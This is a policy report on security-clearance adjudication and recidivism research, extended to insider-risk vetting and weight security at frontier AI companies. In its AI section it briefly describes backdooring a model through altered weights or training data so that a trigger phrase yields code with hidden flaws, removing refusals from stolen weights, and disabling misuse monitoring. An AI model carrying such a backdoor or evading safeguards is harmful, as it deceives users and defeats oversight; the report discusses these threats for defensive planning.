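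Such a study would still leave out the people whom adjudicators refuse. To test whether those refusals make sense, an agency could pick some borderline applicants at random, clear them for posts where they could do little damage, and follow them for a few years.

Nobody has measured most of the links the guidelines draw between past misconduct and security breaches, so the adjudicators could be right or wrong about them. But DOHA's judges presume the link, so the burden of this uncertainty falls almost entirely on applicants.

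### Whether two adjudicators would agree

Even good guidelines will predict badly if the adjudicators applying them reach different decisions. If one would clear an applicant and another would refuse him on the same file, at least one of them is wrong.

Evidence on this is limited and mixed. The Defense Personnel Security Research Center studied the 1997 guidelines and held a workshop for senior adjudicators, which suggested that adjudicators may be highly consistent. But participants in such a workshop are experienced, know they are being watched and can hear their colleagues' views, so they are likely to agree more than adjudicators who work alone.

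The Government Accountability Office's *DOD Personnel* (2001) found that Department of Defense adjudicators, who were then making about 200,000 clearance decisions a year, did not consistently document significant adverse conditions when they decided Top Secret cases. If an adjudicator leaves a serious debt out of his notes, nobody can tell whether he considered and excused it or missed it.

Malmgren, a researcher at Lund University in Sweden, tested individual judgement more directly. He asked 58 people experienced in personnel security assessment to read five applicant profiles with connections to five different countries. They judged whether each profile contained anything relevant to a clearance and rated the applicant's loyalty on a seven-point scale. Their answers varied substantially from person to person. Loyalty is probably one of the hardest qualities to judge from a written profile,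 so adjudicators may agree more about debts or convictions.

A high rate of agreement can also mislead. Two adjudicators who each approved 95 percent of applicants at random would agree on about 90 percent of cases, because both would approve nearly everyone. Researchers therefore need to measure how often adjudicators agree on difficult cases, or how much more often they agree than they would by chance.

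### Formulas against judgement

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert who weighs a case as a whole predicts better than a formula that adds up the same facts. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) concluded that the formula usually did at least as well. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons in 2000, most of them from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63 and the expert in 8, and they did about equally well in the other 65.

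A formula's main advantage is that it gives the same facts the same weight every time. An adjudicator may be stricter after a bad week, or after a case in the news. SEAD 4 allows this kind of variation because it assigns no weights to its nine factors.

Experts do have one recognised advantage over formulas, which is that they can consider relevant facts the formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula may predict that he will go again tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. Vetting files contain many such details. An applicant may have large debts because his house burned down, and a formula that doesn't include fires will count him as irresponsible. Adjudicators can reasonably say that this is why they judge the whole person. The danger is that they start to treat every case as an exception,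 excusing applicants they sympathise with and suspecting hidden flaws in the rest.

It probably isn't possible to build a statistical formula for predicting espionage, because there are too few spies to base it on. Security violations are common enough, and even a crude formula might help. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that giving each relevant factor equal weight often predicts better than an expert's overall impression. An agency could have adjudicators score the main factors separately, compare the total with their overall judgement, and require a written reason whenever the two disagree. It would also have to track the later conduct of the people it cleared to find out which was right.

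## How fast does risk fall after misconduct stops, and do promises help predict it?

If a bad record predicts breaches, it probably predicts them less well as it ages. DOHA's judges give old conduct less weight than recent conduct, but they have no figures for how quickly the risk falls. Criminologists have such figures for crime, because police and courts record new offences and researchers can follow people for decades.

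### Measuring risk year by year

The usual measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that someone will offend in the next period, given that he hasn't offended so far. For year *t* after an arrest:

**h(t) = people whose first new arrest comes in year t ÷ people with no new arrest before year t**

The ODNI reviewers cited a study of 272,111 people who left American prisons in 1994. Police rearrested 67.5 percent of them within three years. About two-thirds of the people rearrested were arrested within the first year, according to *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009). So of every 100 people released, police rearrested about 45 in the first year. They rearrested 22 or 23 of the remaining 55 over the next two years, or about 23 percent a year, roughly half the first-year rate.

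### Why the hazard falls

One explanation is that people change. They get older, marry or find steady work, and each of these makes crime less likely. But the hazard can also fall when nobody changes, because the riskiest people soon offend again and drop out of the group researchers are still counting.

In an invented example, 1,000 people have just left prison. Half have a 40 percent chance of arrest each year, the other half have a 2 percent chance, and these chances never change.

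| Year | High-risk people not yet rearrested | Low-risk people not yet rearrested | Hazard for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 21% |
| 3 | 180 | 480 | 12% |
| 5 | 65 | 461 | 7% |
| 10 | 5 | 417 | 2.5% |

By year 10 the group looks reformed, but in fact almost everyone left in it was low-risk from the start.

Real data don't clearly separate the two explanations. Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame (2012) tested them in *Long-Term Crime Desistance and Recidivism Patterns*, using 18 years of data on people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey. Some had already given up crime when the study began. A model in which each person's risk rises to a turning point and then declines fitted the data best overall. But a simpler model with two groups of people fitted almost as well overall, and better in the later years. Kurlychek and her colleagues took this as a sign that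 the gradual decline comes from the changing make-up of the group.

*Statement of Shawn D. Bushway* notes that time since the last conviction may be a good signal of low risk without being its cause. Whether it is the cause doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how risky an applicant is today, but it does matter for what a waiting period achieves. If time is only a signal, making an applicant wait another year does nothing to reform him and only gives the government another year of evidence, which it might be able to get faster in some other way.

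### Eight years after a robbery

Blumstein and Nakamura studied when an old arrest no longer gives an employer useful information. They obtained New York State's records on more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in 1980, and used them to track new arrests over the next 27 years. They concentrated on people who were 16, 18 or 20 at that first arrest, and counted new arrests for anything except drink-driving. They then looked for the point at which the hazard of a new arrest fell to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age.

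| First arrest | At 16 | At 18 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

A person arrested for robbery at 18 was no riskier than his peers after about eight clean years. The ODNI reviewers used this example in 2011 to show that a criminal record loses its predictive value over time.

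The finding is less reassuring for an adjudicator than it sounds, because at 7.7 years the former robber still had a 9.6 percent chance of arrest in the following year. His risk matched that of his peers only because they included active criminals. The general rate divides arrests by population, so a man with five arrests in a year counts five times, whereas the hazard counts each former offender once. This slightly overstates the general population's risk and so understates how long the former robber's risk takes to fall to the same level.

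Most people who apply for a clearance presumably have no criminal record, so it is more useful to compare former offenders with people who have never been arrested. Blumstein and Nakamura estimated that people with no prior arrest had less than a 3 percent chance of arrest in a year, even at age 16. The risk for people with an old arrest came very close to this level but stayed slightly above it, even after 20 years. The necessary wait therefore depends on how much extra risk the employer will accept. If the employer would accept 5 extra percentage points, someone arrested at 18 needed 8.0 years without another arrest if the first was for a violent offence, and 4.8 if it was for a property offence. But 5 extra points would more than double a base risk of under 3 percent, and a more cautious employer would have to wait longer.

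In *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2012) repeated the work with New Yorkers first arrested in 1985 and 1990, and with records from Florida and Illinois, this time using fixed thresholds. The figures below are averages over the three New York groups, for people first arrested at 19 or 20.

| First arrest | Years until the yearly risk is below 10% | Years until it is below 3% |
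|---|---|---|
| Violent offence | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| Drug offence | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Property offence | 3.1 | 8.6 |

The results for different years were mostly within a year or two of each other. Among people convicted in the three states, the waits were similar or somewhat longer. Their risk took about 14 years to fall below 3 percent for violence and about 9 for property crime.

Other researchers have found broadly similar periods. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway's 2006 study, *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism*, followed men born in Philadelphia in 1958. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports in *Megan Kurlychek* that people with and without records became similar in risk after six to seven years but never quite matched. In police data on people born in 1942 in Racine, Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway found little or no distinguishable difference in risk after about seven years.

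These results mostly cover young people with short records. *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) used long-term Dutch data that also covered older people and those with longer records. Young first offenders took about ten years to resemble people without convictions, and older offenders took considerably less time. People with long criminal histories took more than 20 years or never reached that point.

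All these studies measure detected crime, so someone with no arrests in a given year may still have offended. *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance on the Dark Figure* describes a court dispute over a model of sexual reoffending that assumed constant risk. An expert witness objected that the data show risk changing over time. If police catch the same share of offences every year, the true risk is higher than the measured risk but falls in much the same way. If offenders get better at avoiding arrest, part of the measured fall comes from undetected offences rather than less offending.

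### Starting from the day of the check

A risk score calculated when someone leaves prison is out of date by the time they apply for a job ten years later. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in the RAND research brief *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction*, therefore proposed a "reset principle", under which anyone running a background check estimates the risk as of that day. They built a model that does this from North Carolina conviction records covering more than a million people. After enough time without a conviction, even people who started with the highest risk came to look much like those who started with the lowest. This is more hopeful for people with long records than the Dutch result, but RAND used a different comparison group, other people with convictions.

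RAND also found that most people with a conviction never get another. This is consistent with the 1994 prison figures, which describe a different group. Frequent offenders go to prison often, so they make up a large share of the people released in any one year. The full report, *Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022), warns policymakers not to mistake such a group for everyone with a conviction. An adjudicator who assumes that the typical person with a conviction is like the typical released prisoner will overestimate that person's risk.

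Later work supports resetting. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* found that models which ignore offence-free time become significantly less accurate as the years pass. In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) built a new model from seven states' records from 1992 to 2021. It outperformed some existing ways of judging job candidates, but problems of fairness and practical use remained. One is that any such model inherits any racial bias in policing and the courts.

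DOHA's hearing judges already follow the reset principle to some extent, because they consider conduct up to the day the record closes. But the appeal board gives an applicant no credit for staying off drugs for another eight months while his appeal is pending.

### Dependence and occasional use

Reoffending research is a poor guide to drug use because any single use of marijuana rarely leads to arrest. Clinical research tracks drug use more directly, but mostly in people with a substance use disorder.

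The diagnostic manual that the ODNI reviewers used in 2011 divided recovery from dependence into stages. After one month without meeting any criterion for abuse or dependence, a person was in early full remission for the next 11 months, and in sustained full remission after that. Someone who met one or more criteria again, but not enough for a diagnosis, was in partial remission. The reviewers wrote that early full remission predicts sustained remission but doesn't guarantee it. They cited a study that followed people for two years after alcohol treatment and compared those who abstained throughout the first 12 months with those who didn't.

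Adjudicators look for abstinence, but the clinical criteria for remission concern harm and loss of control. A former alcoholic who now has an occasional beer without trouble could therefore count as being in full remission. An applicant who smokes marijuana twice a year may never have met any of the clinical criteria, but under Guideline H each use restarts his period of abstinence.

*The Effectiveness of Germany's Compulsory Forensic Addiction Treatment* gives an idea of how long the risk lasts for people with serious addictions. It compared about 280 treated offenders with a similar number of matched prisoners, and reported the share with no new entry in their criminal record after each year at risk. Those shares give the hazard for each year, which is the proportion of people with no new entry at the start of the year who got one during it. For example, 69.9 percent of patients had no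 new entry after one year and 55.9 percent after two, so the hazard in the second year was (69.9 − 55.9) ÷ 69.9, or 20 percent.

| Year at risk | Hazard for patients | Hazard for prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 19% |
| 6 | 3% | 5% |
| 7 | 2% | 5% |

The hazard stayed at 10 percent or more for five years, even among the patients, before becoming low. The last figures are based on few people, because only about 107 patients still had a clean record after year five. They also count only new offences, so they may miss patients who relapsed without committing one.

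This curve doesn't fit someone like the engineer whom Ross cleared, who had no recorded addiction. Without a compulsion to overcome, an occasional user can quit by deciding that the drug isn't worth his job, and he may decide that overnight. An adjudicator has less reason to worry that he will relapse than that he will change his mind once he has the clearance.

The ODNI reviewers also asked whether the years of dependence of someone in remission may have been part of a wider pattern of unreliability, one that continues even if he never relapses. A clean drug test can't rule out such a pattern.

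### What a promise can add

Even an applicant who expects to use drugs again has good reason to sign a statement of intent to abstain. If he refuses, he will probably be denied a clearance, whereas signing hurts him only if he uses drugs again and someone finds out. If an occasional user has a 10 percent chance of being caught each year, he can expect to keep his job for about ten years. If random testing raised that chance to 50 percent, he could expect to last about two years, which would make a false promise much less attractive.

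For the same reason, the statement can have only a limited deterrent effect on drug use. Suppose agencies revoke the clearances of 80 percent of the users they catch who never signed, and 95 percent of those who did. If a user has a 10 percent chance of being caught each year, signing raises his yearly risk of losing his clearance from 8 percent to 9.5 percent. Doubling the chance of being caught would raise it to 16 percent without a signature. These figures are invented, but they suggest that extra testing would deter more drug use than extra signatures.

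Before SEAD 4, the guidelines asked for a statement "with automatic revocation of clearance for any violation". The ODNI reviewers thought this went too far in deciding the result of any relapse in advance, and proposed the present, milder wording. They said the milder wording matched what agencies actually did, so agencies probably didn't always carry out the older threat.

Signing a statement might still help some people keep a sincere resolution. In a 2006 meta-analysis of experiments that had changed people's intentions, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran found that behaviour also changed, but by less. So even an adjudicator who is convinced that an applicant has sincerely changed his mind has to allow for his behaviour changing less than his intentions. An agency could test whether signing helps by asking a random half of its borderline applicants to sign a statement and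 comparing the two groups' later drug tests.

Evidence of rehabilitation other than promises may also be weaker than it looks. *Criminal Records, Positive Credentials and Recidivism* examined people who had failed a criminal background check for a job and asked for reconsideration. Their position is close to that of an applicant before DOHA. Completed programmes and recommendations from former employers were associated with getting clearance to work, but none of the rehabilitation evidence these people submitted was associated with less reoffending.

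This suggests that judges should be careful about preferring one contesting applicant to another because he submitted more such evidence. It doesn't show that the evidence is worthless in general, because everyone in the sample had contested the refusal. That persistence may itself be a sign of lower risk, which could have left little for a reference letter to add. A drug awareness certificate takes an afternoon or a few weeks to get. Bushway's statement listed signs of low risk in ex-offenders that are harder to fake, including abstinence from drugs and alcohol and a full year in the same job.

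### The waits that judges accept

In the eight drug decisions compared earlier, judges accepted waits as short as 15 months and rejected others as long as 22 months. Accepting the shorter waits looks lenient compared with the criminologists' figures. A New Yorker first arrested for a drug offence at 19 or 20 took about four years to fall below a 10 percent yearly risk of arrest, and almost 12 years to fall below 3 percent.

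The two sets of figures aren't really comparable, though. Most drug users never get arrested, and those who do probably have more trouble in their lives than an engineer with a degree and a steady job. The applicants were also mostly older than 20, and risk falls faster for older people. But smoking marijuana again is much easier than getting arrested again, so relapse into use could be more common than the arrest figures suggest. These curves therefore can't establish how many months should pass before someone gets a clearance.

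The shape of the curves is more useful. The hazard usually falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so six more clean months should lower a judge's estimate of risk a lot for someone who stopped a year ago, but very little for someone who stopped six years ago. Judges are right to pay close attention to months in the first two years after misconduct stops. But the curves have no sudden drop at 15 months or at 22, so the difference between those two periods doesn't by itself justify clearing one applicant and refusing another.

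A broken promise can be such a reason. In the invented example of 1,000 people, those who offend again come overwhelmingly from the high-risk half. Likewise, an applicant who has quit and started again has given some evidence that he belongs to the high-risk group. The Dutch finding on long criminal histories is consistent with this, and gives some support to judges who want more from a man with ten years of heavy use than from someone who experimented at college.

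The value of a clean record also depends on whether the person was being watched. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* describes people whose hazard, unusually, stayed about level for ten years and then fell sharply. This may be due to chance or slow courts, but supervision in the community may also have kept their early rate down. An applicant is under a kind of supervision while his case is open. The man Cefola refused knew throughout his six clean months that a judge would ask about them. Six months of abstinence before he applied would have been better evidence.

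### From staying clean to keeping secrets

All of this research concerns whether people return to crime or drugs. Adjudicators use it, or their own sense of it, to judge whether someone will break security rules. They assume that someone who is less likely to reoffend is also less likely to break those rules, an assumption that the ODNI reviewers' consultants found had not been tested.

Whether staying clean predicts care with secrets probably depends on why people stay clean. If clean time mainly separates people with a lasting disregard for rules from people without one, then someone who has gone five years without an offence is probably careful in general, and is likely to be careful with secrets too. But if an applicant gave up marijuana only because his employer tests for it, his abstinence shows that he responds to drug tests and is weak evidence that he will lock a safe when nobody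 checks. The evidence that risk falls over time because higher-risk people reoffend and drop out of the group is therefore mildly encouraging for adjudicators, though it comes from convicted felons in one New Jersey county.

The comparison of vetting files with violation records suggested earlier could also test this assumption if it included dates. For each cleared person who admitted past drug use or had a criminal record, researchers would need the dates of the last incident, the clearance and any later security violation. They could then check whether the hazard rate for violations was lower among people who had gone longer without an incident before clearance. If 10 percent of those who had stopped less than two years before clearance later committed a violation, compared with 7 percent of those who had stopped more than five years before, about 1,400 people in each group would usually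 be enough to detect the difference. A comparison group with no such history would show whether the risk ever falls to the ordinary level.

As in the studies of Army waivers, selection would distort the result, here by making recent quitters look safer than they are. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing adjudicators. If DCSA assigns similar files to strict and lenient adjudicators more or less at random, the lenient ones will clear some people after 12 months whom the strict ones would have refused. If the people cleared by lenient adjudicators went on to commit no more violations than those cleared by strict ones, the longer waits would be keeping good employees out of government without reducing violations.

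## Who can reach frontier AI model weights, and how they are vetted now

Most of the research on prediction covers spies, soldiers and people with criminal records. Staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, also have access to something foreign governments want, the model weights. But most of them don't need a government clearance, so their employers decide whom to trust and publish far less about their reasoning than DOHA does.

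### Why someone would want the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them. A company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, electricity and research to produce them. Anyone who copies them can run the finished model with suitable software and enough chips. The company cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password.

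A thief also escapes the company's safeguards. Companies train their public models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and they can close the accounts of customers who keep trying. Someone who has the weights can usually train the refusals away, and the company can't see what they ask the model.

A saboteur could alter the weights or the training data without taking anything. The altered model could work normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase, and then write code with a hidden flaw. The company might not notice for a long time.

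In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect frontier model weights to become more valuable as models take over AI research. A company might then earn more by using its best model in-house than by selling access to it, and anyone who stole the weights would gain a model that could do much of a research department's work.

The large size of the weights file gives defenders some help. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but sending it over a network would take a thief about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about six months at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still can't send them out quickly.

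### What different employees can reach

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes grading AI company staff by how much harm their access would let them do, as the government does for its own jobs. Most employees, such as recruiters, accountants and many engineers, never need access to an unreleased model. For these employees, who may know the company's plans and customers, the article proposes checking little more than their immigration status and whether they are on government lists of restricted people.

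Researchers who query unreleased models can do more damage. They normally can't copy a model's weights by asking it questions, but the internal version is typically more capable and less restricted than the public one. Someone who tests whether it can help design a pathogen or break into a network may see answers that the company wants to keep from the public. A dishonest researcher could also save many answers and train a second model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

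Staff who can alter safeguards could switch off a filter for one customer or stop the system that monitors for misuse. The few who can move the raw weights could give away the whole model at once. Just Security puts both groups in its top tier, which makes sense if the tiers are based on possible harm. One reason to vet people who can copy the weights more strictly is that a company can't get the copies back, though it can turn a safeguard back on once it discovers the problem.

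In practice, an engineer without permission to read the weights may still be able to gain access by changing the software on the machines that store them, or the list of who has permission. Outsiders can also take over an employee's account and gain its access, however well the employee was vetted. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

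### Research secrets leak by other routes

A competitor who learns how a company trained its model may be able to train a similar one without stealing any weights. Far more people know something about the methods than can reach the weights, and the information is harder to protect. Employees discuss it in meetings and chat channels, write it into code, and remember it when they change jobs. xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files.

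OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the weights.

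AI companies' chat channels have leaked too. In 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's and took details about GPT-4. In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had reached channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records.

The two best-known insider cases also concern secrets other than weights.

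### Linwei Ding at Google

In March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*. A grand jury had indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two technology companies in China. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information.

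Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to the indictment, began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. Within weeks, a Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company. According to the indictment, he also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

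Published accounts of the case mention no arrest, drug use, bad debt or broken security rule before the thefts. An adjudicator applying SEAD 4 would have asked about his ties to China under Guideline B. But Just Security cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, so such ties alone would flag a large share of the field. The clearer warning signs appeared after Google hired him: a second job, absences and large uploads. A credit or police check would have missed them, but Google had the upload and badge records.

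### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, so the claims below about his conduct are allegations.

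Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build and encrypt a recorder, then installed it in an office on 28 September, CBS News reports. They say he exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly agreed, but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. Prosecutors also say he had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for three days after his arrest. Reuters adds that he allegedly used an AI tool for OpenAI's staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

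Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the accused man's impressive earlier record. He studied computer science and engineering at MIT, interned at Akamai, SAP and Microsoft, and worked in Silicon Valley for years. He had also said he hoped to return one day to the technology industry in Saudi Arabia. A vetting officer would have asked about that, but engineers working abroad commonly say such things, and it is a poor reason to suspect anyone of planting a microphone.

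Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, so if prosecutors are right that the messages ran throughout that year, some came before he started. Those early messages are the only thing in either man's known history that a good interview before hiring might have turned up. But he would have had to mention them, and knowing a member of the royal family is not proof of bad intent. His finances showed no obvious warning sign either, since OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and had granted him $2.2 million in shares.

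Both cases resemble the pattern CPNI found in British insider cases, where most of the employees acted on intentions they formed after joining. Two cases are too few to establish that the same pattern holds at AI companies, and nobody knows how many thieves have gone undetected.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published what they check before hiring someone, or what finding would keep an employee away from the weights. They have disclosed more about training, limits on access and the security specialists they employ.

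The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026, in an article carried by Mint, that OpenAI's training sessions warn employees about strangers who befriend them at a playground, spies who offer romance, and people who listen in cafés. The company also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning staff are working for someone else. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. A spokesperson said that OpenAI has a security team with experience in insider risk, physical security, and information security.

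This training helps an honest employee recognise an approach from a spy. It does much less about an employee who welcomes one.

Companies have begun hiring people to look for that kind of employee. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks recruitment, considers counter-intelligence hiring new at frontier AI companies, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia have all advertised such posts in the past couple of years, most of them paying between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

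Limits on access are harder to judge from outside. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to model weights and restricted how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. In August 2026, as part of OpenAI's *security sprint*, the executive now in charge of securing the company's internal systems reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

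All of these schemes are weak at the top of an organization. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security chiefs, told Reuters that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do. Government vetting has a similar gap, since SEAD 4 doesn't apply to the President.

### What former staff say was missing

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had raised concerns about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some left meetings with its leaders and board believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

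The complaints were that too many people could read the shared code and that research notes were kept on Slack and GitHub, where a determined intruder might find them. Another was that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models, even though employees often modified them. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work, now reviews its tools regularly, and invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states.

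The staff objected that an unreliable person at OpenAI could see too much, not that the company had hired unreliable people. Their complaints are closer to the case for limiting access than to the adjudicators' case for judging character. But the staff were mostly describing what they could see. An engineer can notice an unlocked repository but can't tell how carefully the company vetted a colleague.

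### RAND's five levels

Current proposals for protecting weights start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that RAND published in 2024. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its researchers mapped 38 ways of attacking an AI company and estimated how feasible each was. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably defeat:

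- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who take whatever easy target they find
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies
- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations

A company at SL2 could therefore keep out many hackers and still lose its weights to one dishonest employee. At SL4 and SL5, defenders must also expect a foreign state to recruit or plant an insider and help that person. Nevo, who led the RAND work, has since called in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach SL5.

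A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, is trying to work out what SL5 would require. It says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

### The SL5 Standard

The task force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but that doesn't commit their companies to following it. The standard gives every post one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for baseline corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights.

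| Level | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Non-disclosure agreement, periodic criminal record checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

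Obligations become stricter at each step from SenL-3 upwards. The March version also had people at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modelled on the government's form. The company would check the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files. An applicant who lied would risk losing the job, but not the federal prosecution that can follow a lie on the real SF-86.

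The company would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1, the lowest level, and every 13 months at SenL-5, the highest. On average, a new problem would arise nine months before the next check at SenL-1 and six and a half months before it at SenL-5, a difference of only two and a half months. Alfozan had been at OpenAI for about 15 months when the FBI arrested him, so on an 18-month cycle he would not yet have been rescreened.

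The SenL-3 rules fit the two known cases surprisingly well. Ding had second jobs, and Alfozan allegedly had regular contact with a foreign royal. But both rules rely on employees to report themselves, and someone who is stealing files has a strong reason not to. The rules may be most useful because they let a company that discovers an unreported contact act on the failure to report, without having to prove espionage. It's also uncertain whether either man would have been at SenL-3, because the levels are based on access to protected models and critical systems, and someone could hide a microphone in a meeting room without access to either.

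Thiergart and colleagues supplement vetting with a two-person rule. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights, and a second authorised person must approve it. In the most secure areas, two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort. They say these controls matter more because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. A state that recruits both people can still defeat the rule, so the underlying government guidance suggests rotating the pairs.

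### The June 2026 revision

The SL5 Task Force's standard was last updated on 4 June 2026 and is still version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). Its revised screening rules, in *Personnel Screening*, no longer mention a Private SF-86. They describe vetting for the highest levels as "an active area of research" and offer two routes.

One option is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates company staff under its existing powers. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance, but a partnership needs the government's agreement and perhaps a new law. The other option is the SenL system, which companies can run by themselves, although it would work much better if the government shared information. The 18-month and 13-month intervals apply only to the SenL system. A partnership would follow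 the government's own reinvestigation rules.

The rest of the scheme has changed little. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the two-person rule and the interviews for SenL-4 and SenL-5. It still lists as unresolved whether private vetting can ever be good enough, how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the laws of California and Illinois allow companies to monitor staff as closely as the overview proposes.

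The standard gives little guidance on how to judge what the screening finds. It leaves the adjudication criteria to a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, dated November 2025, and it is unclear whether the task force has made the full text public. Without those criteria, an outsider can't tell whether an old arrest or last year's marijuana use would keep a researcher from SenL-5, how long he would have to wait, or whether he could contest the decision.

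### Washington's offer of help

The government has offered to help with vetting. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and running joint security tests.

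The deadline passed on 3 October, six days before Alfozan's arrest. By early December none of the agencies appeared to have announced a vetting scheme. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish anything, so some may be helping companies quietly. It also doesn't require either the agencies or the companies to include vetting.

Such help could be valuable. An employer may learn that an applicant has a friend in a foreign trade office, but only the government is likely to know that the friend is an intelligence officer. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect the sources, but the employee might never learn why he lost his job. An applicant for a clearance has a right to written reasons and a hearing, whereas NSPM-11 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

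### The export letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, even inside the United States. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

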